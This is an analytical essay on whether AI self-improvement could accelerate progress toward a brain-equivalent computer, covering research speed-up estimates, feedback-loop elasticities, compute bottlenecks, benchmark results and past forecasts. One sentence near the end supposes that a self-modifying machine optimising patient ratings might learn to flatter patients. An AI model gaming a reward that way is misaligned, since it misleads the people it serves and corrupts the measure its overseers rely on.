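
In April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI's effect was still "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace of progress. It said the acceleration came mainly from engineering rather than research judgement. A modest finding from a company that sells the tools deserves some weight, although Anthropic has not published its method.

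Kwa shows how this can be true even if engineers write eight times as much code. He starts with a standard formula from economics:

researcher's output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

The exponents are elasticities, and they reflect his assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83 times. But research also needs compute for experiments. For this step Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

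pace of research = researchers' output^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With the same compute, 2.83 times the output makes research 1.77 times as fast. The table also shows the results if AI code is wordier than human code, or if coding was only a third of the job.

| | Kwa's basic case | AI code is 1.8 times as wordy | Coding was a third of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 times | 4.4 times | 8 times |
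| Researcher's output | 2.8 times | 2.1 times | 2 times |
| Pace of research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's basic case would rise to 3.2 times the output and about 1.9 times the pace. By these formulas, the pace doubles only when each researcher produces about 3.5 times as much.

Kwa stresses that this is his own view and that others at METR disagree. One weak point is his assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. His result barely changes if this elasticity of substitution is between 0.5 and 2, but Demirer and colleagues' estimate is 0.25. Kwa rejects such low values for Anthropic because even 0.3 would imply that its researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its researchers spend their time.

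Even a 1.5-fold speed-up would matter for the forecast. In the earlier example, a speed-up of 1.56 brought the brain-equivalent computer forward by nearly six years. But that example assumed all the remaining work would speed up by that much, whereas these estimates are for one company that is unusually well placed to use AI.

Amodei's statement in September that recursive self-improvement is starting can be true even if AI has not doubled the pace. AI had five more months to improve after Anthropic's judgement in April, and AI is only one reason for progress. If a laboratory's compute triples in a year, as Kwa says it currently does, research becomes 1.6 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, without any extra help from AI. People inside the laboratory would notice the faster progress, but could not easily tell how much of it came from the added compute.

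Outsiders can check the overall pace with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Coding agents can't have started that acceleration, because Anthropic did not release Claude Code until February 2025.

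The trend has been fairly steady since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had risen 14 points a year over the previous two years, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points a year. If AI had doubled the pace during that time and nothing else had changed, the index would be rising by nearly 30 points a year.

AI may have contributed to progress even if the trend is steady. Improvements may be getting harder to find, in which case progress might have slowed without AI's help. A point on the index may also represent more progress at the top of the scale than lower down. Finally, research takes time to reach a finished model. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so models released by September probably benefited little from AI-led research.

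## Whether each gain leads to larger gains or smaller ones

Premise 5 of the argument is that the gains from self-programming do not run out. The gains could grow from one generation of AI to the next, because better AI does more of the research, or shrink, because each discovery leaves harder problems to solve.

### Harder problems, more researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared how fast technologies improved with how much research went into them. Their study is the source of the 18-fold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites. Because chips kept improving at a steady rate, the average researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to each doubling by the end as at the start. The study also found falling returns in farming and other fields.

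AI research has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of discoveries that can't be made again: developers removed duplicated text from the web pages they train models on, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Falling returns do not slow progress if research effort grows fast enough to make up for them. Chip companies had to get most of the extra effort by hiring more people. An AI developer gets some of it from its own product, since a better model does more useful research and more copies of a more efficient model can run on the same chips. Premise 5 therefore depends on whether each improvement adds enough research effort to achieve the next, harder one.

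### A loop with three steps

Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a loop. Suppose a developer's human staff and chips stay the same.

1. Research effort improves the algorithms, so algorithmic efficiency rises.
2. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model.
3. The more capable model adds to research effort.

Research effort here means everything that goes into finding better algorithms: people's work, AI's work and the compute for experiments. Each step has an elasticity, and progress keeps accelerating by itself only if

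return to research × capability gained from efficiency × research effort gained from capability > 1.

The return to research is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that developers get from each doubling of research effort. It already accounts for discoveries becoming harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so the return is 1.

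They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Across past models, the score rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as many points as doubling compute.

Nobody has properly measured how much research effort each extra point adds, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much it would have to add to pass the test. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 is about 1, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

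They look at a longer period to see how close the loop is to this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output, or about 9% per point, compounded. The 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by 48%, less than the 100% needed to meet the condition.

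A loop can fail this test and still speed up research a good deal. With these numbers, the three elasticities multiply to 0.56. If research effort doubles because of something outside the loop, such as new staff, better AI adds a further 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, then 0.18, for a total that approaches 2.3 doublings. If staff and chips kept growing steadily, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. That could bring a brain-equivalent computer forward by years, but the acceleration would end when staff and chips stopped growing.

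### Changing the inputs

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, which researchers disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates but do the calculation only for threefold growth. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, with everything else unchanged.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
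|---|---|---|---|
| Main stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Main stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Main stage of training (the paper's choice) | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of development | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to 7%. The claimed gain of 9% per point would exceed that, so AI progress would already be accelerating by itself.

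But the other inputs would probably change too. If algorithms are improving faster than in the older estimates, that may be partly because developers are putting in more effort. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute it uses to run coding models suggests that they are. If research effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, rather than threefold, the condition would fail again.

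Tenfold growth also fits badly with the figure of 6.5 points. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year as well, and both added points at that rate, Epoch AI's index should have risen by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by about 15. Threefold growth would give about 18, which is much closer. Tenfold growth would match the actual rise only if the figure were about 3.8 points instead of 6.5, and the threshold would then be 12%.

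The fourfold gain is probably too high, since people easily overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if the staff were right, their estimate covers only their own output, which is one part of research effort. By Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used, quadrupling researchers' output while compute stays the same makes research 2.1 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that is about 5% per point, below even the 7% threshold.

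The loop may well be stronger than this, because the 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and AI may have added little at first and much more recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. The condition was probably not met on average over the period, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it is met now. Developers could help by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models.

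### If machines did all the research

Eth and Davidson considered a later stage, when AI systems can do all the work of AI research. At that stage, doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1. They put the return between 1 and 4. The other central estimates Tadepalli collected range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

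Small differences around 1 matter a lot. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 12 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 1.89 (language models) | 12 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
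| 4 (top of Eth and Davidson's range) | 12 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

At 1.07, someone watching the first few doublings would hardly notice the acceleration. At 4, the fourth doubling takes only ten or eleven weeks.

Tadepalli objects to models that treat extra copies as a substitute for better researchers. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions, that efficiency rise fast enough to supply more AI work from the same chips and that AI take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else, while if AI only learns new tasks, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI work across more of them.

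Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work still left to people. If people did 40% of the work today, they would do 16% after one doubling and about 6% after two. This is more than three times as fast as the condition requires. The estimate may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks have clear goals and much research does not.

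Efficiency only just passes, with a return of 1.07 and a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. This figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The draws are more useful for showing that researchers need to measure the speed of algorithmic progress, which is the largest uncertainty here and can also reverse the result of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of the fifth with the slowest.

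### Whether scarce compute would stop the loop

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, which can be a bottleneck. In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends on the strength of such bottlenecks, the share of tasks AI performs, and how productive it is at them.

Suppose research depends equally on thinking and experimental compute, and AI supplies 100 times as much thinking while the chips stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort does not quite double, and no amount of further thinking will take it past double.

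*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If compute substitutes easily for staff, the companies should have bought far more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate was 2.58, which would leave self-sustaining acceleration possible.

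But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Those experiments became more expensive because the biggest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra thinking is useless without more large experiments, and a software loop would almost certainly fade.

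The data cannot show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

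Eth and Davidson's reply, that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, holds only if results from small experiments carry over to large models. If the best model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the company has 10²⁶ FLOP for research, it can run one full-size experiment, however good its algorithms are. If trials a thousandth of that size reliably predict full-size results, it can run 1,000 of them instead. Machines might also become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small trials, a possibility that Whitfill and Wu leave out.

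Some evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. Researchers had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

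Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher level that takes more compute. They extrapolate that it reaches 352-fold in the larger training runs of 2023. The other change was a better rule for balancing model size against data, which added another 3.7-fold gain. Measured in doublings, the two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for.

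The extrapolation is long, since none of the trained models had more than about 30 million weights. Researchers also disagree about what produced past gains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, attribute them largely to many small changes that added up.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a developer with a fixed number of chips could not count on past rates of algorithmic progress. It might also reject a design as important as the transformer because it looked unimpressive in a small test. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because their budgets kept growing. With fixed budgets, people or machines would have more reason to look for methods that improve small models. Developers have not had to try this on a large scale, so the past is a poor guide to how well it would work.

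### Picking the low apples

Automated research could also stall because agents find only the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If 60 of 100 apples are within reach, the robot soon picks nearly all 60. Running it again, or buying a second robot, adds almost nothing. A person is slower but can reach all 100. In their model,

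share of apples remaining = λe^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ)e^(−hx).

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and robots, and h and a are the rates at which they find apples. Spending on robots appears only in the first term, so the high apples stay on the tree until people pick them, however much the developer spends on robots.

In this model, each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, after which the pace returns to that of the human researchers. For progress to keep accelerating without people, the discoveries that one generation makes must enable the next to make an even larger batch. In terms of time horizons, each doubling must lead to improvements that more than double the horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many useful discoveries lie just beyond the reach of current AI, which nobody knows in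 advance.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what AI agents can achieve. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, in 77 improvements. Muon, a new training method contributed by humans, cut the time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. One replaced code with a faster library function, and the other merged two operations on the graphics chip.

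METR (2026) used the contest to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value than agents. It estimated from interviews with contestants that each further 1% gain costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, enough to pay people for only one or two such gains. This fits the apple-picking model well.

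The evidence is still limited. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and the contestants had already found unusually many of the easy improvements. The Decoder adds that the study tested agents working alone, whereas AI researchers mostly use them as tools. A person who knows when to stop an agent and try a new idea might do better than either alone. Newer models may also do much better. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, and The Decoder suggests that the same ability could help in the speedrun.

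Even a loop that sustains itself for a while may eventually stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a graphics chip at 50% of its maximum speed. AI might improve the code very quickly, but could only double its speed. The acceleration would then end unless AI had also learned to improve something else.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes such temporary acceleration with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It compares how much each gain in AI adds to later research with how quickly the research gets harder. Gains grow from one generation to the next when the number is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. The number falls below 1 as researchers exhaust one approach, and a major discovery can raise it again.

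Burtsev also shows that the time it takes to build a new model limits the acceleration. If the number is 1.5 and each generation takes a year, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold a year, even with unlimited researchers.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose there are two, and each improvement leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the company that made it and 0.4 times as large at its rival. Each company's gains would shrink every generation if it learned only from itself, but the two companies' combined gains multiply by 1.1. A measurement at Anthropic alone could therefore be below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

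## Which brain functions machines still lack

Premise 6 of the argument is that self-programming will speed up the development of every brain function. If it doesn't speed up one that is slow to build, that function will delay the brain-equivalent computer.

### A list of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI models on ten human mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its skill at each. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of mental tests by looking for skills that tend to go together. Testers give the models tasks adapted from tests for people. For long-term memory, for example, they might ask for an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day.

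| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory (holding information in mind while using it) | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
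| Speed at simple tasks | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total doubled in about two and a half years, but three of the abilities did not improve, so the total is a poor guide to when the last ability will arrive. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90% and still forget a new colleague's name overnight. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding made-up answers, for visual reasoning such as picturing a rotated shape, and for working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

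These scores are now old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original figures in November. Evidence about newer models must come from separate tests.

The list also leaves out some of what brains do. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and muscles. The list omits conscious experience and emotion, though some questions are about what another person knows or believes. It also omits control of the heartbeat and body temperature, but a computer has neither. Movement is the most serious omission for a computer that only has to match the brain's performance.

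*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that testing the ten abilities measures breadth but does not require a model to act on its own initiative or show that its skills carry over to new conditions. A model that scores 100% might therefore still fall short of a brain-equivalent computer.

### Lasting memory

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once its training ends. Anything a user tells it goes into its context, the text it can consult while it works, and is lost when the conversation ends. Developers get around this by having the program save notes and put them back into the context next time. This works for facts such as a client's address, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a mechanic's ability to diagnose an engine by its sound.

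The alternative is continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights as it works. But a neural network often gets worse at old tasks when it trains on new ones. A model that spent a month learning one company's accounts might become worse at tax law. People forget things too, but a month in a new job does not usually damage what they learned in the last one.

### Learning from a few examples

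François Chollet, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion appeared earlier, designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two, a system sees pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. For instance, the coloured shapes might all fall to the bottom. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), each puzzle typically has only two to six examples, and the rule is different every time. For the harder version, ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

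The best models have nearly closed this gap. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

But these models had already learned from an enormous amount of text before they saw the puzzles. CompressARC, a system with no such preparation, solved 20–34% of the first set and about 4% of the second, according to ARC Prize. Cognizant trained a small model on ARC puzzles alone, including many altered copies, and it solved 76% of the first set and 17% of the second. Children also bring years of experience to the puzzles, so it is fair for a model to have some prior training. After vast training, models have become good at learning a new rule quickly, but they still need far more training material than a child does.

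### Exploring an unfamiliar setting

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. People solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level,

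score = (person's actions ÷ machine's actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the machine needs 20, the machine gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model wandered about before winning, as well as that it failed.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score with ARC Prize's standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
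| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, with the standard harness (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In the same month, it scored 99.9% with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

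In these games, retaining earlier work made a bigger difference than reasoning for longer. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

The standard scores are better for comparing models, though they may not be perfectly fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface without the latest memory features. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what a machine can do, because a brain-equivalent computer may use any memory system. OpenAI also didn't design its memory features for these particular games. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness to score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but scored 0% on one they didn't.

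With its memory features, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In another set-up, it could run its own code, and it wrote tools for each game. For one maze, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to deal with guards and predict their patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This use of programming to explore an unfamiliar place is some evidence for premise 6.

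In April 2026, before these results, Chollet said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By November, OpenAI's best listed score was 100%, and Google's and Anthropic's were above 97%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts either harness, so those figures may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. But Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 0.42% in October.

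ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and people attempted about nine of them in 90 minutes. A perfect score shows that a model can find its way around a small, orderly environment for about ten minutes, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform in its first month in a real workplace.

### Long jobs on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is closer to a workplace, giving agents 108 professional jobs on an ordinary desktop computer. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. To finish a job, the agent has to carry information between programs and work from realistic files and past records. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure that the test's creators analysed, including losing track of requirements, losing track of information found along the way, and failing to check the work.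 For example, an agent might collect the right receipts for an expense claim but forget the limit on hotel costs by the time it fills in the form.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes two scores for the test, a partial score that gives credit for each part of a job and a binary score that counts a job only if every part is right. The two can differ greatly. If a job has 20 independent steps and an agent gets each right 97% of the time, its partial score will average 97%, but it will complete the whole job correctly only 54% of the time.

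Length alone does not explain the difficulty, since METR has measured time horizons about ten times as long on mostly software tasks. Those tasks have clearer goals, and the information they require is easier to find. A better harness may reduce the remaining difficulty. LongHorizon-Harness, for example, lets an agent type commands as well as click on menus, and self-programming machines are already good at finding such improvements.

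Machines have narrowed the gap with people in reliability at computer work, but they have not closed it. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as leading the field in computer use, but a model can be ahead of other models and still be less reliable than a person. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) later reported a test in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Some people would also fail this strict standard, but anyone who relied on the model for the other 37.5% would sometimes get a wrong answer.

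### Physical skill

In an experiment called Project Fetch, teams of Anthropic employees, some with access to Claude and some without, programmed a robot dog to find and retrieve a beach ball. The company later repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. According to Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), the model was about 20 times as fast as the previous year's best team, which had used an older Claude, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

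That result is a small version of the problem with premise 6. Connecting a camera and writing a program to detect a ball are software tasks, and the model completed them quickly. Getting hold of the ball also depends on friction, timing and the exact position of the dog's legs, which nobody can determine from the code. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested control at several levels, the most basic being direct motor commands. At a higher level, a model can give an instruction such as "walk to the ball" and let another program control the legs, but someone has to supply that program.

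Self-programming can help with physical skill if machines can run the experiments themselves. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes ENPIRE, a system announced in June 2026 that checks whether each attempt succeeded and automatically resets the robot's workspace, so a person doesn't have to replace every cut zip-tie. Teams of coding agents devised training methods, tried them on real robots and kept the changes that raised the success rate.

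Real robots cannot practise faster than the physical world allows. If an attempt and reset together take one minute, one robot would need nine and a half years for five million attempts, about the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in training. A hundred robots would need 35 days. A large company could afford that for one skill, but a robot that has learned to cut zip-ties has not learned to change a baby's nappy. Simulated practice is faster, but it helps only if the simulation reproduces things like soft cloth and slippery skin accurately enough.

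### Narrow and broad abilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect output in the wider economy. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow ones, so it could speed up without faster progress at most other jobs. But they expect such an acceleration to also include much of mathematics and programming, because answers in those fields are easy to check. It might eventually spread to work that is harder to check.

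Broad abilities will also accelerate only if they gain enough from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose a doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements come 15% faster, but each improvement now adds 19% less to broad abilities. Those abilities will then improve at 1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93 times their previous rate. AI research would accelerate while progress towards a useful household robot slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if broad abilities need data that better algorithms cannot supply.

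They also expect AI to help more with some kinds of AI research than others, because some results are easier to check. It should help most with work that a computer can test immediately, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with designing a new kind of model, which may take a large training run to judge.

The table sorts the missing functions in the same way. The times are rough.

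| Function | How to check an attempt | How long a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a game | The game keeps score | Minutes |
| Office work on a computer | Compare the finished files with a model answer | Minutes, once someone has written the test |
| Handling a familiar object | Cameras and sensors | Minutes, plus time to reset |
| Remembering what happened | Ask about it later | As long as the memory has to last |
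| Handling unfamiliar objects in people's homes | Try many homes | Weeks or months |
| Learning a job among other people | Ask those people | Months or years |

So far, the evidence fits this order fairly well. Scores rose fastest on the games, office work is improving, and the robot dog still hasn't retrieved the ball. Self-programming will probably take longest to reach the last two functions, especially where a job combines them. A nurse, for example, learns over many months which patients play down their pain, and has to lift them without hurting them. A machine can't quickly test whether a change to its code has made it better at this work.

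Developers could replace a slow check with a quick one, such as asking patients to rate a five-minute conversation. But a machine that changes itself to raise that rating might learn to flatter patients, much as one of Eurisko's rules got credit for discoveries made by other rules.

### One discovery for all the gaps

A machine may not have to master each skill separately. People are not born knowing how to nurse patients, drive cars or repair engines, but they learn each skill with far less practice than today's machines need. If AI research produced a learning method as good as theirs, it might close most of the gaps in the table at once. Finding that method is a problem in AI research, so a machine with only narrow abilities might solve it.

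A discovery made for one task has spread to others before. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate text, and developers later used it for images, speech and robots. Cognizant's small model is also mildly encouraging, because it did well on the easier puzzles without the broad training that large models get.

A method of learning dexterity with much less practice would bring the brain-equivalent computer sooner. In an earlier example, self-programming machines finished every function except dexterity in 5 years, while dexterity took 20 years of practice with real robots. Suppose that after 5 years the machines find a method that needs only a tenth as much practice. The remaining 15 years would shrink to 18 months, and the computer would arrive after 6.5 years instead of 20. One trained robot could then pass its skill to all the others as a file.

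This reply depends on whether machines can recognise the right method when they find it. They could do some of the testing quickly, by measuring how many actions a new design needs to learn a thousand unfamiliar games. But a method that does well in games with fixed rules may do badly in a kitchen. Small experiments can also undervalue designs that work best in large models, and the transformer may have been one of these. Genewein and colleagues treat a shift to a new kind of AI and recursive improvement as separate routes to more advanced AI, which could happen at the same time. Their forecasts exclude progress in robotics.

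### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model of that world, learned largely from video and other sensory data, to predict what its actions will do.

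The robot dog and GPT-5's lack of lasting memory both fit LeCun's view. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against part of it. Astra wrote down the rules of an unfamiliar game in a compact notation and used them to plan several moves ahead, which requires at least a simple model of the game's world. LeCun could fairly answer that a few lines of notation can describe a grid of coloured squares but not the behaviour of a physical object such as a wet bar of soap.

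The evidence against LeCun would be stronger if a language model learned to tidy strangers' kitchens after a few weeks of practice and could still do it a year later without forgetting its other skills. People would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model, because LeCun could say that engineers had taken his advice if they added cameras, a new kind of memory and a separate program that predicts movement.

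Even if he is right, people could still build a brain-equivalent computer with another design. Language models might help find that design, since a machine can do useful research on a better kind of AI without being that kind itself. His objection is a stronger argument against forecasts that simply extend the recent progress of language models, because those forecasts leave out the time needed to invent a replacement.

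## What past and present forecasts say

Forecasts of when machines will reach human level range from the 1980s to "never". They depend heavily on how the question is worded, and few surveys have directly covered brain-equivalent computers.

Two forecasts from the 2000s came close. One was Bainbridge's 2005 survey, which gave a median date of 2085 for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". His 26 experts had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, few of them worked in AI.

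In 2006, attendees at AI@50, a conference marking 50 years of AI research, answered the informal poll question "when will computers be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence?" AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* records that 41% chose "More than 50 years" and another 41% chose "Never". The number of respondents is unclear, and many were probably students. Some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Someone who agrees with Searle could answer "never" and still expect computers to do every job, so the poll is weak evidence of how well respondents expected computers to perform.

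### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec and Kurzweil both gave dates for hardware as well as for abilities, and several of those dates have now passed.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: a supercomputer as fast as the brain (10¹² operations per second) | about 2000 | On time |
| Moravec, mid-1980s: 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | On time |
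| Moravec, 1990s: 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 | about 2030 | On course |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for $1,000 | about 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1990: a computer beats the best chess players | 2000 | Three years early |
| Kurzweil, 1999: people dictate most text instead of typing it | 2009 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1999: large mobile robots do simple household chores | 2010 | Missed |
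| Kurzweil, 2017: computers match people wherever people are still ahead | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1999: a freely moving machine has a person's intellectual abilities | 2040 | Not yet due |

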